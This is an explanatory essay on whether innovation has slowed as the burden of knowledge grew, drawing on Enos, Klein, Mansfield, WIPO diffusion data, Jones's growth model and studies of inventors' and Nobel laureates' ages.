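# Has science-based innovation slowed as the burden of knowledge grew?

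## What does it mean to say that innovation has slowed?

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount that newcomers to a field must learn before they can add something new. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2005) built a theory of innovation on the observations that innovators are not born at the knowledge frontier (the most advanced knowledge in a field, from which new work starts) and that the frontier moves. If it moves outward, each generation has more to learn. Its members can study for longer, or master a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

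Several trends seem to fit this picture. Inventors start later, teams have grown, and each step of progress appears to take more research than it once did. Economists disagree about what these trends mean. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists the main replies: that ideas are getting cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that research is as efficient as ever but its results have become less disruptive. Other economists have criticised these replies.

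Meanwhile, many writers on technology say that inventions are taking less and less time to come into use. This view and the claim of a slowdown could both be right, because "slow" has several meanings and most of the figures in the dispute relate to only one of them.

### Invention, introduction and spread

Economists usually divide the life of a new technology into stages. Invention is the conception of a new product or process. Commercial introduction is its first sale or use in business. Spread, or diffusion, is its adoption by other firms, households and countries. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, dates the first such sequences in economics to the late 1940s and early 1950s. Economists often use "innovation" to mean only commercial introduction, though in everyday use it covers the whole process.

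The invention-to-introduction lag is the calendar time between an invention and its first commercial sale or use. Measuring it requires a rule for dating both events. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) dated invention to the earliest conception of a product in substantially its commercial form, and introduction to the first commercial application or sale. By that rule, xerography, the dry copying process, had a lag of 13 years, from its invention by Chester Carlson in 1937 to its introduction by the Haloid company in 1950.

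A new technology spreads afterwards, at its own pace. Mansfield, Mettler and Packard (1980), in *Technology and Productivity in the United States*, give the example of discrete semiconductors, which are single components such as transistors. Their share of the combined American output of semiconductors and receiving tubes, the older technology, rose from 7 percent in 1953 to 51 percent by 1959.

Fixing the dates takes more judgement than the definitions suggest. The first commercially successful process for "cracking" oil, which splits heavy hydrocarbons into gasoline, began operating in 1913. Enos gives its lag as 24 years counting from an English patent of 1889, and as 3 years counting from the refinery manager William Burton's own design of 1910. The end date can vary too. L. Edward Klein, a licensing director at the chemical company Monsanto, reviewed the evidence on lags in *From Invention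 to Commercialization* (1977). Klein counted an innovation as complete only when a year's income from it covered that year's expenses, and reproduced a list on which Carlson's invention takes 22 years instead of 13. Comparing average lags from two studies is therefore of little use unless both lags were measured between the same kinds of event.

### The claim that the lag has shrunk

According to the popular account, the lag between invention and market introduction shrank over the twentieth century, from perhaps a generation for inventions of the 1800s to a few years for modern ones. Enos's list of 35 products and processes appears to support this. The lags average 13.6 years and range from 1 year for Freon refrigerants to 79 years for the fluorescent lamp. The eight inventions from the nineteenth century took about 33 years on average to reach the market, and the 22 from 1900 to 1945 took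 about 8.

The list is weak support, though. Enos chose cases whose dates were easy to find, and all had reached the market by 1953. An invention of 1940 that needed forty years could not have appeared on a list from around 1960, so for recent inventions such a list includes only the quick successes. The list also includes five inventions from the eighteenth century, such as the spinning jenny and James Watt's steam engine. Their lags average about 6 years, which is hard to reconcile with a steady shortening. Enos also followed a single industry, oil cracking, and lags did not shrink there. Three processes conceived in 1909 took 11 to 13 years to reach commercial operation, and one from 1937 took 13.

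Klein thought the popular notion that lags had shortened was wrong. The review cites a study by the research institute Battelle of nine innovations, including the heart pacemaker, hybrid corn and the video tape recorder. Their lags averaged 18 years, and those of the three completed in 1960 or later averaged 19. Nine cases are very few, and Klein was defending long patent terms, which long lags help to justify. Still, the Battelle figures do not have quite the same bias as Enos's list, because grouping innovations by completion date leaves room for long lags among the recent ones.

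The case for acceleration is much better for the spread of technologies. In the foreword to its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, compares the telegraph, which took decades to spread around the world after the 1840s, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a background paper covering 31 technologies and 139 countries, finds that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. These lags are averages over many countries, so they can fall because a technology reaches the hundredth country sooner, even if its first sale anywhere comes as late as ever.

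Evidence from within one country shows a similar but weaker trend. Mansfield and colleagues report a study of 23 chemical processes in which firms imitated the more recent ones faster, after allowing for profitability. In a separate sample from several industries, the time an innovation took to go from 20 to 80 percent adoption fell by only about 0.4 percent a year, which could easily have been due to chance.

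### Three meanings of "slower"

The claim that innovation has slowed can mean that the lag between an invention and its introduction has grown. It can also mean that each advance requires more person-years of research, regardless of how much calendar time passes. Or it can mean that the rate of progress has fallen, so that advances arrive less often or add less each year.

Effort per advance can rise without lengthening the lag. Ten people can finish a project that needs 20 person-years of work in two years. If the project needs five times as much work, or 100 person-years, fifty people can still finish it in two years.

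What happens to the rate of progress depends on how many researchers the field has. If work divides freely among people and every project succeeds, two formulas cover the matter:

- lag = person-years per advance ÷ team size
- advances per year = number of researchers ÷ person-years per advance

The first formula does not include the total number of researchers, and the second does not include team size. The table shows four imaginary fields.

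| Field | Researchers | Person-years per advance | Team size | Lag in years | Advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Harder problems, five times the researchers | 500 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| Harder problems, no extra researchers | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Same problems, smaller teams | 100 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Someone who looked only at product launch dates would see no change in the field with five times the researchers, even though each product now takes five times as much work. In the field with smaller teams, research is as productive as before, but they would see lags double.

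Oil refining offers a rough historical parallel. Standard Oil of New Jersey developed the Tube and Tank cracking process from a 1909 invention and put it into operation in 1922. It later led a group of companies that developed Fluid Catalytic Cracking from a 1929 invention and opened the first plant in 1942. Both processes took 13 years to get from invention to operation. Enos estimates that Tube and Tank cost the innovating companies $3.5 million and the Fluid process more than $30 million. Refinery wages rose by about half between 1922 and 1942, so the cost rose more than fivefold when measured by the labour the money could buy. However, the two processes were not equal achievements, and the Fluid process may have cost more because it was a bigger advance. Any measure of effort per advance has this difficulty, because it requires a judgement about what counts as one advance.

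Effort and the rate of progress can also diverge across whole economies. Jones notes that research employment in the leading economies rose dramatically while productivity growth stayed flat. Each unit of progress therefore took more effort, even though the rate of progress did not fall.

The arithmetic also leaves out work that can't be divided among more people. Klein gives the example of agricultural chemicals, where the "two-year" feeding studies for safety took two and a half to three years to prepare and carry out. Fifty people could not finish such a study in a few weeks. For the compounds that American regulators registered in 1974 and 1975, an average of 97 months had passed since discovery, 42 of them between the first application for an experimental registration and full approval. In fields like this one, tests and rules can lengthen the lag whether or not ideas become harder to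 find.

### Four signs, and what each one measures

Four kinds of evidence dominate the debate over whether innovation has become harder or slower:

- The age at which people make their first and their greatest inventions bears on effort per advance. Years of training are part of what an advance costs, even though no project budget includes them. A later start can also lower the rate of progress, if it leaves fewer working years for research and nobody else fills the gap.
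- Team size bears on effort per advance as well, but only together with the length of projects. Ten people for one year and five people for two years make the same ten person-years.
- Research productivity is the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the number of effective researchers, which economists calculate as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. It is the counterpart of effort per advance: when research productivity halves, the same growth needs twice the researchers. Multiplying it by the number of effective researchers gives the rate of progress.
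- Development time, from invention or early research to a product on the market, bears on the lag.

Only development time measures a lag directly. An inventor who files a first patent at 31 instead of 29 may still see the product on sale within the same number of years, and a team of six may finish sooner than a team of three. Rising ages, growing teams and falling research productivity, even if real, are therefore evidence that advances take more work, but they do not refute the claim that the lag has shrunk.

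Jones's data show that the effort and the time innovation requires can be only loosely related. Besides age and team size, Jones measured the time between an inventor's successive patent applications. This interval is a measure of pace, though not of the lag from invention to introduction, and it showed no decisive trend between 1975 and 1993. It shortened in 19 of 36 technical fields and lengthened in 11, including drugs and biotechnology.

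### The yardsticks

Researchers cannot count advances in knowledge directly, so they rely on proxies, and their choice of proxy can affect whether innovation appears to have slowed. Castellacci and colleagues distinguish at least five measures of research productivity and conclude that they do not move together. For example, publications per researcher have risen sharply, while measures of novelty and disruption have not risen similarly.

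A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and the patent office publishes the details. Patents are useful to economists because each one lists a date, the inventors and a technical classification. But a patent count gives every patent the same weight, whether it protects the transistor or a minor improvement to a hinge. Mansfield and colleagues show that American inventors' successful applications fell from about 46,300 in 1969 to 41,600 in 1973. Invention may have fallen by a tenth, or firms may have stopped patenting minor ideas, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

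Citations are the references that a paper or patent makes to earlier work. Researchers use them to judge how much, and how soon, later work drew on an invention. In WIPO's *Global trends of technological knowledge diffusion*, the average time from filing a patent to its first citation from abroad falls from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to less than 2 years by 2020. During the 2010s, biopharmaceutical patents went from being cited abroad faster than average to slower than average. These figures measure how fast knowledge spreads, and a foreign citation can come long before any product does. Citations also do not always show what an inventor drew on. Patent examiners add some of them, for inventions the applicant may never have seen, and applicants sometimes leave out references for strategic reasons.

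Total factor productivity measures the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Mansfield and colleagues give a simple version of the index, q ÷ (zl + vk), where q, l and k are output, labour and capital as percentages of their levels in a base year, and z and v are the shares of labour and capital in the value of that year's output. If output is 130, labour is 110 and capital is 120, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, then combined inputs are 113. The index is 130 ÷ 113, or about 1.15, so the economy produces about 15 percent more per unit of combined input than in the base year. Economists commonly interpret that increase as technological progress.

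But it is a remainder, so it also includes whatever else affects output. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance", a phrase that appears in BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System 1880-1990*. In Edward Denison's estimates for the United States, reproduced by Mansfield and colleagues, the remainder is labelled "advances in knowledge and not elsewhere classified". It added 1.6 percentage points a year to the growth of income per worker from 1969 to 1973, then subtracted 0.7 points a year from 1973 to 1976. Knowledge of how to produce things had presumably not shrunk. Oil prices had quadrupled in the meantime, and some economists blamed them for much of the drop, though Denison doubted that they could explain a large part of it.

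## How could accumulated knowledge make innovation harder?

People can inherit a factory, but even the child of two chemists has to learn chemistry from the beginning. Jones bases the theory of the burden of knowledge on this difference. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 of seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that newcomers must first climb onto those shoulders by learning what earlier scientists knew.

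The theory is a mathematical model in which each person chooses between two careers. Production workers need no education and earn a wage. Innovators first pay for an education, then earn money by licensing their ideas to firms. People choose the career in which they expect to earn more, so in equilibrium lifetime earnings are the same in both, after subtracting the cost of education.

### The circle of knowledge

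Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle, with stretches for fields such as electronics, biochemistry and economics. An innovator picks a point on the circle and learns the stretch next to it. The share of the circle this stretch covers, b, is the innovator's breadth of expertise. Someone with b = 0.1 masters a tenth of the circle.

Knowledge also has a depth, D, which is how much a person must learn at any one point to reach the frontier there. The total amount an innovator learns is therefore breadth times depth, and the education costs

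E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε sets how steeply the cost rises. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Depth can change as technology improves. Jones writes

D = X^δ

where X is the level of productivity in the economy. If δ is 1, a doubling of productivity doubles what a newcomer must learn at each point. If δ is 0.5, the same doubling adds about 41 percent. If δ is negative, new ideas replace or simplify old ones, and newcomers have less to learn than before. Jones makes no assumption about which of these is the case.

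Depth (D) includes only what a newcomer needs to learn, so it differs from the size of the literature. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, counts 941,000 journal articles published in 2006 and finds that the yearly number had been growing by 5.5 percent a year, which doubles it every 13 years. Scientists who can absorb only a fixed number of articles know a share of the total that shrinks at the same rate. But most articles are not prerequisites for anything, so their number doesn't measure D.

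### Where ideas come from

Once trained, innovators have ideas at random. Their productivity, meaning the rate at which one innovator can expect to add to the productivity of the economy, is

θ = X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

where L is the number of innovators who share the same specialty. The model has five exponents in all. The values in the table make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the examples |
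|---|---|---|
| ε | How steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned | 2 |
| δ | How fast knowledge deepens as technology improves | varies |
| χ | How much existing technology helps innovators (positive) or hinders them (negative) | 0.5 |
| σ | How much innovators in the same specialty duplicate each other's work | 0.2 |
| β | How much breadth of expertise adds to productivity | 1 |

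The burden of knowledge makes innovation harder through β, which measures how strongly an innovator's productivity depends on breadth of expertise. People with broader expertise have more facts, theories and methods to combine, so they have more or better ideas. If β is 1, an innovator with half the breadth is half as productive.

Carrying out an idea requires expertise over a stretch k of the circle. An innovator whose expertise covers a shorter stretch, b, needs partners. The size of the team is k divided by b, rounded up. An idea that spans 0.6 of the circle takes three people who each master 0.25 of it, or four who each master 0.15.

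Jones illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff, an engineer, had the idea and worked out the theory with a colleague, Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin, who did know, took on that step.

Forming a team takes no time or resources in the model, so large teams do not themselves slow progress. Teams are large because each member's expertise is narrow, and progress suffers because narrow experts are less inventive individually. Real teams also have to find members and coordinate their work, which would slow progress further.

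### When people specialise

Innovators broaden their expertise until a little more breadth would cost as much as it earned. One percent more breadth raises their income from ideas by β percent and the cost of their education by ε percent. At the best choice these two sums of money are equal, so education always takes the same share of an innovator's income, β/ε. With the values in the table that share is half. (If β were larger than ε, breadth would be such a bargain that everyone would learn everything.)

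Several results follow from this constant share. If the economy grows at rate g, lifetime incomes grow at rate g, and so does spending on education. According to the cost formula, spending on education grows at ε times the sum of two rates: the growth of breadth and the growth of depth. Depth grows at δ × g. Rearranging gives

growth of breadth = (1/ε − δ) × g

Breadth therefore shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε, meaning that knowledge deepens faster than innovators' capacity to pay for learning grows. Each generation is richer than the last and can afford to learn 1/ε percent more for every percent of economic growth. If knowledge deepens more slowly than that, innovators can reach the frontier and still broaden their expertise.

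When ε is 2, the threshold for δ is 0.5. If δ is 0.25, newcomers have more to learn every year but still become broader.

Teams grow under the same condition, because people with narrower expertise need more partners for the same idea. Narrow experts might only think of narrow ideas, however, in which case k would shrink along with b. Jones finds in a simple case that teams still grow if the span of people's ideas shrinks proportionally less than the span of their expertise.

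### The effect on growth

The growth rate of technology is the number of innovators times their average productivity, divided by the current level of technology. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. Technology grows at g. The number of innovators grows with the population, at a rate called gL. Productivity per innovator changes for three reasons: better technology adds χ × g, crowding subtracts σ × gL, and the change in breadth contributes β × (1/ε − δ) × g. So

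g = gL + χg − σgL − β(δ − 1/ε)g

and solving for g gives the growth formula:

g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

It holds as long as the denominator is positive. The next table applies it to a population growing 1 percent a year.

| δ | Growth of technology, % a year | Growth of spending on education, % a year | Change in breadth, % a year | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.2 | +0.8 | shrink |
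| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | stay the same |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | grow |

Raising δ from 0.5 to 1 halves the growth rate. The size of this effect depends on β, which sets how much breadth matters to inventiveness. Lowering β to 0.5 would make growth at δ = 1 about 1.1 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

The formula also implies that growth stops if the population stops growing, as in earlier growth models. Each innovator's contribution shrinks relative to existing technology, and only a growing number of innovators can make up for it. The exception is when the bottom of the fraction is exactly zero, where a constant number of innovators could sustain growth. With the values above, that would require χ to be 1.5 when δ is 1.

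In the basic model, education costs money but no time. Jones also works out a version in which it takes up the first years of a career, so that longer training leaves fewer years for inventing. Growth then suffers even if nobody becomes narrower. For the case where breadth stays constant, the formula is

g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + (α/ε)(φ + gL))

where α sets how much training lengthens as people learn more and φ is the yearly chance of death. Suppose α is 8 and φ is 2 percent. Growth is then about 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.6, while training lengthens by about five years per century.

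Longer training might also discourage talented people from becoming researchers. The 2005 model, which assumes everyone is equally talented, doesn't include this effect. In the 2010 paper, Jones makes the common assumption that people value income a year from now about 10 percent less than income today. Under that assumption, the delay of six to eight years that Jones estimates for the twentieth century cuts the value of a scientific career by 45 to 55 percent. Growing markets offset much of this loss for commercial inventors by making patents more valuable, but they help basic researchers less, since the results of basic research often have no market.

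### Six predictions

The model yields three predictions about change over time and three about differences between fields:

1. Each generation of innovators gets more education than the last.
2. Innovators become more specialised, but only if δ is greater than 1/ε.
3. Teams grow, under the same condition.
4. At any one time, innovators are more specialised in fields where knowledge is deeper.
5. Teams are larger in those fields.
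6. The amount of education is the same in every field.

The last of these, that innovators in deeper fields don't study for longer, is the least intuitive. People avoid fields that pay badly for the effort, and the reduced crowding raises incomes there until they are equal across fields. Education takes the same share of income in every field, so equal incomes mean equal education. Innovators in a field that is twice as deep therefore learn the same amount as others and cover half the breadth.

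Jones finds evidence in American patent data consistent with all six. This is weaker evidence than six successful forecasts would be, because the 2009 version presents the six facts first and then a model of how they could arise together. Some of the facts also have simpler explanations. For example, inventors in different fields might start at similar ages because university degrees take a similar number of years in most subjects.

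The first prediction would hold even if the burden of knowledge weren't growing. In the model, people study more because education pays better as markets and incomes grow. In the table above, education grows fastest in the economy where δ is lowest. The rising age at which inventors start is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they have more to learn.

The evidence comes from combining that trend with growing specialisation. The amount a person learns is breadth times depth, so depth is the amount learned divided by breadth. If innovators learn 20 percent more than their predecessors and cover 10 percent less of the circle, depth has risen by a third (1.2 ÷ 0.9). If they instead cover 20 percent more, depth has not changed. Specialisation alone would be as ambiguous as longer training alone, because people might specialise to finish their studies sooner. Longer training together with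 narrower expertise is hard to explain unless the frontier has moved away.

This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that time spent in training measures how much people learn. Universities may keep young researchers in junior positions for longer because more of them compete for each permanent post, and funders may prefer narrow, safe projects. Careers would then start later and become narrower even if knowledge were no deeper than before. The patent data count somewhat against this explanation, because Jones finds the same trends in corporate and government research, but they do not rule it out, since inventors at companies usually went to university first.

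### How this differs from fishing out

Another explanation for rising effort per advance is fishing out, the idea that people make the easiest discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. Unlike the burden of knowledge, it doesn't depend on how much researchers must learn before they can contribute. If a pill could give students all existing knowledge, the burden of knowledge would disappear, but the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make.

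In the model, fishing out corresponds to a negative χ and can reduce growth by exactly as much as a growing burden of knowledge does. For example, technology and spending on education both grow by 0.53 percent a year in an economy with fishing out (χ = −0.5, δ = 0.5) and in one with a fast-growing burden (χ = 0.5, δ = 1.5). The only visible difference is that innovators in the second economy narrow their expertise by 0.53 percent a year and work in growing teams.

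Figures on research productivity and the age at which people start therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Data on specialisation and teams can show that the burden of knowledge is growing, but not that it is the only problem. Jones accepts that fishing out may be happening at the same time and leaves a precise test of it to future research. The distinction matters in practice because better teaching could lighten the burden of knowledge but could not replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

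### Do newcomers have to learn the old knowledge?

Much knowledge goes out of date. Medieval astronomers spent years mastering epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy had used to describe how the planets move. After Johannes Kepler showed in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, astronomy students no longer needed them. People can also use knowledge they have never learned, because it is built into tools. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer doesn't need to know how to make a chip.

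These examples are a good reason not to assume that the burden must grow, but they are consistent with the model, which allows for both possibilities. If new ideas replace old ones, δ is negative. If new technology is a tool that people can use without understanding it, X rises and D does not, so δ is low. The burden depends on how much newcomers have to learn, minus what they can now skip.

*Knowledge Transmission Within and Across Age Groups of Inventors* (Esposito, 2024) offers evidence that inventors' knowledge loses value. The study covers 13,305 American patent inventors who died before the age of 60 and 56,700 of their co-inventors. Esposito compared the co-inventors' patents in the ten years before and after the death. Those who lost a partner aged 20 to 44 produced about 8.5 percent fewer patents a year afterward than those who lost a partner aged 45 to 59. For patents in the top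 quarter by citations, the gap was about 13 percent. If knowledge simply accumulated, losing an older and more experienced partner should have reduced output more.

Esposito then looked for the reason. Younger partners had newer knowledge, in that their patents cited more recent patents and ones that many other inventors were also building on. They had not simply been more productive or worked more closely with the survivors. When Esposito allowed for the differences in the patents they cited, the gap between the effects of losing a younger and an older partner shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The gap was also larger in fast-moving fields. Esposito concludes that ideas depreciate, and that growth models which ignore this, including Jones's, may overstate how much newcomers have to learn.

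The 2005 model allows depth to fall as technology advances, so the criticism is not quite fair to it. The data are also less damaging to the theory than they first seem. Losing a partner hurt most when the partner was aged 30 to 44. Losing one in their twenties hurt no more than losing one over 45, as one would expect if people need years of learning before they have much to contribute. Allowing for newer knowledge removed only about a quarter to a half of the gap in total patents, and the remaining gap was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. Some of it may reflect retirement, because the effect was largest 10 to 12 years after the death, when many of the older partners would have stopped inventing anyway.

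Newcomers may still have to learn knowledge that no longer leads to new inventions, as engineers do with the quadratic formula. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* shows that this holds strongly in mathematics, which British students still learn in roughly the order people discovered it. They learn arithmetic, known to the Babylonians around 2000 BC, at age 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14, and calculus, from the late seventeenth century, at 16 to 18. They learn measure theory, from around 1900, at 22 at the earliest, and students at master's level learn nothing discovered later than that.

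Mathematics is an extreme case because a proved theorem stays true, unlike a theory of planetary motion, which can turn out to be wrong. δ probably differs a great deal between fields and should be lowest where new methods completely replace old ones.

Obsolescence could itself slow progress, in which case the objection would replace one reason for the slowing with another. According to *A Case Against Experience as a Central Driver of Innovation*, UCLA Anderson Review's short account of the study, Esposito argues that obsolescence could help explain why American research spending has yielded less over the decades. If experienced researchers' knowledge loses its value quickly, part of what they spent years learning is wasted.

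### Two escapes

If technological progress always deepens knowledge quickly enough to force people to specialise, the model implies a permanent drag on growth. Jones describes two ways the economy could avoid this drag.

The first is that knowledge becomes more useful. Newcomers then have more to learn, but what they learn makes them inventive enough to make up for their narrower expertise. In the formula, this means a higher χ. With δ at 1, raising χ from 0.5 to 1 brings growth back from 0.8 to 1.6 percent a year. Jones sees no sign of this in the twentieth century, when research effort rose steeply and productivity growth did not, but the model allows that it could happen later.

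The second escape is a scientific revolution that simplifies a field, so that D falls. Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed between 1900 and 1927, may be an example. In the 2010 paper, Jones describes a study he did with the economist Bruce Weinberg on the ages of Nobel Prize winners over this period. In physics, the ages at which future laureates received their doctorates and did their prize-winning work fell to their lowest point in the late 1920s, while both ages kept rising in other fields.

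Young physicists also finished their doctorates earlier in those years, which suggests that they had less to learn. Their elders' resistance to the new theory might by itself explain why they did well, but not why they finished earlier. The ages in physics began to rise again once quantum mechanics was established. This evidence comes from a single episode and a small number of exceptional people.

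Better teaching, like a simpler field, would reduce the time and effort needed to reach the frontier of knowledge. Jones therefore considers the efficiency of education an important influence on long-run growth. But a single improvement in teaching would help only for a while if knowledge kept deepening. Physiology probably also limits how fast people can learn, although AI systems might get around this limit by doing some of the learning for them.

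## Do people make their first and greatest inventions later in life?

If newcomers have more to learn than their predecessors did, they should make their first contributions later in life. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) looked for this delay among the most successful innovators of the twentieth century. He studied the 547 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics between 1901 and 2003, and 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology, such as Frank Whittle, who developed the jet engine, and Steve Wozniak, who built an early personal computer. Only 7 percent of the people appear in both groups.

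The relevant date is when the laureates did their research, often decades before they won the prize. Jones found the dates in biographies for all but three of them. About a quarter had made several contributions over a number of years, and for these Jones used the middle year.

The laureates and the inventors both made their great achievements at an average age of about 39. Only 7 percent of them had done so by 26, the age at which Albert Einstein and Paul Dirac made major contributions to physics. Over the century the average age rose by 5.8 years among the laureates and 4.9 years among the inventors. The figure for inventors is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 9.4 years.

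When Jones compared people who worked in the same field and came from the same country, the rise was larger, about 8 years in both groups. A shift in great innovation toward fields and countries where people tend to succeed young had hidden part of the increase.

### An older population or a later start?

The average age of discoverers could have risen just because the population aged, without any change in people's careers. Suppose 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds are equally inventive. If there are twice as many 30-year-olds, they make two thirds of the discoveries, and the average discoverer is about 37. If the two groups become equal in size, the average rises to 40.

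Jones separates the two effects with a formula for the probability that a given discovery comes from someone of age a:

P(a) = p(a) × x(a) ÷ (the sum of p × x over all ages)

Here p(a) is the share of the population aged a, and x(a), which Jones calls innovation potential, is the average inventiveness of people that age compared with people of other ages. Jones takes p from the census and P from the ages of the great innovators, and uses them to estimate x.

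Jones models innovation potential over a lifetime as the product of two S-shaped curves. The first rises as people finish their training and begin active research, and its midpoint is the average age at which careers start. The second falls as people slow down or retire. Jones let both midpoints shift gradually over the century to test whether careers had changed at the beginning, at the end or both.

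Jones fitted the model to 294 American-born innovators, because good data on the population's age were hard to find for other countries. The estimated age at which innovators began active work rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, while the later curve hardly moved. The age of greatest potential rose from about 30 to nearly 40.

The 8-year delay is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 14 years. The estimate falls to about 5 years when Jones includes innovators from other countries while still using American population figures.

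Jones divided the 8-year rise in the age at great achievement between two causes by holding each fixed as it was in 1950 while the other changed. The later start to careers alone raises the average age by about 5 years, or about 60 percent of the rise, and the ageing of the population alone raises it by about 3 years, or about 40 percent.

These shares would differ in other periods. Most of the population effect came in the first two thirds of the century, and baby boomers made the American workforce younger in the 1970s and 1980s. The boomers have since grown old, and Nintil's *Age and science* quotes a study which finds that they account for much of the recent ageing of the scientific workforce. Any rise in scientists' average age since the 1990s therefore needs a similar correction.

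Careers get shorter when people start later but don't finish later. Jones estimates that innovative potential has fallen by half at about age 46. Someone who started at 24 had 22 years before that point, and the later start removed 8 of them. After allowing for the gradual rise and fall of potential with age, Jones estimates that the later start reduced lifetime potential by 30 percent.

This figure is based on the assumption that people who have finished training are as inventive as their predecessors were at the same age. If longer training made everyone more inventive afterwards, the loss was smaller, but the model can't show whether it did because it compares age groups with one another.

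Jones also estimates that the average American research worker contributed 32 percent as much to productivity growth in 2000 as in 1900, and attributes nearly half of this decline to shorter careers. That share seems too high, because the effects of separate causes multiply rather than add. A 30 percent loss from shorter careers leaves 0.70 of the original contribution, and other causes must then reduce that by a further 54 percent to reach 0.32. By this reckoning, shorter careers explain about a third of the decline.

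### Is training the reason?

Future laureates did spend longer in education. Jones found the date of the highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, for 93 percent of them, and their age at receiving it rose by about 4 years per century. Other scientists show a similar trend. Jones cites a report by the National Research Council, an American advisory body, which found that the age at doctorate rose in all major fields between 1967 and 1986 because students spent longer in doctoral programmes.

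Four years is only half of the estimated 8-year delay. Some of the rest may come from the junior research posts that many scientists now hold after their doctorates. The estimates are also imprecise enough that doctorates might explain the whole delay.

The two world wars allowed a test of whether innovators need their training. When war broke out in 1914 and 1939, some future laureates had finished their undergraduate degrees but not their doctorates, so the wars interrupted their training at a time they had not chosen. If they did not need the part they missed, they could have skipped it and caught up with everyone else. Otherwise, they would have had to make up the lost years and would have reached their achievements later.

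The table shows how many years later than other laureates they reached each stage, or how much longer it took them. The ranges come from estimates with and without adjustments for field and country.

| Outcome | First World War (10 people) | Second World War (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra years between degrees | 2.2 to 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Extra years of age at doctorate | 1.9 to 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
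| Extra years of age at prize-winning work | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.3 to 2.7 |

The Second World War seems to have delayed both degrees and discoveries. The First World War delayed degrees, but Jones finds almost no effect on the age at discovery. This is weak evidence against the theory because the estimate is based on only 10 people, and the war could have made their discoveries anywhere from about five years earlier to almost six years later.

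A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the war groups would include more slow finishers even if the wars had delayed nobody. A student who takes six years between degrees is twice as likely to be between them on a given date as one who takes three. Repeating the comparison for a peacetime date, such as 1925, would show how much this matters.

The evidence from the wars also doesn't show why people went back to finish their degrees. They may have needed the knowledge, or the certificate to get a job.

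### The exception in physics

A better test would be a field in which training became shorter, as it briefly did in physics during the quantum revolution. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, studied 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine up to 2008. In all three fields, laureates were much older on average when they did their prize-winning work at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

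| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Increase in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

These increases are probably larger than the true ones. Nobel Prizes go only to living people, and the data stop in 2008. Someone who did great work in 1990 at age 35 could still win in 2030, but someone who did it at 65 would have had to win much sooner. Prizes awarded after 2008 for work from this period will therefore go mostly to people who were young when they did it, and the averages in the third column will fall.

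Grouping laureates by the date of the prize avoids this problem. Bjørk (2019), in *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, averaged the ages at which 178 recent laureates published the papers cited in the Nobel Foundation's background documents. The averages were 42.0 in physics, 46.5 in chemistry and 45.1 in medicine. For laureates from 1901 to 1950, the averages in an earlier study were 35.4, 38.3 and 41.9. The averages therefore rose by about 7, 8 and 3 years, although the two studies dated the work slightly differently.

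In medicine, the age at which laureates did their prize-winning work may have stopped rising by the middle of the twentieth century. Akst's *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* describes a comparison of medicine laureates from 1950 to 1982 with those from 1983 to 2015. The later group were 7.6 years older when they won, but had done the work at about the same age.

Physics laureates did their prize-winning work much younger for a time in the early 20th century. The share who had done it by age 30 peaked at 31 percent around 1923. The share who had done it by 40 reached 78 percent around 1934, then fell to 19 percent by 2000.

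Werner Heisenberg's career suggests that by the 1920s a newcomer needed to know little of the older physics. He nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, but at 23 he developed matrix mechanics, the first consistent form of quantum mechanics.

Jones and Weinberg found that shifts in the share of theoretical work explain part of the fall and rise in the age at which physicists did their great work. Theorists in their data did theirs 4.4 years earlier than experimenters on average, and the theoretical share of prize-winning physics peaked at 46 percent around 1933. But ages also fell and then rose within each group.

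They then looked at the 100 most-cited papers of each year in each field and measured the age of the work these papers cited. Physics' reliance on recent work, relative to other sciences, peaked around 1935. Individual physicists also began drawing less on older work during their careers, so the shift was not just due to young people entering the field.

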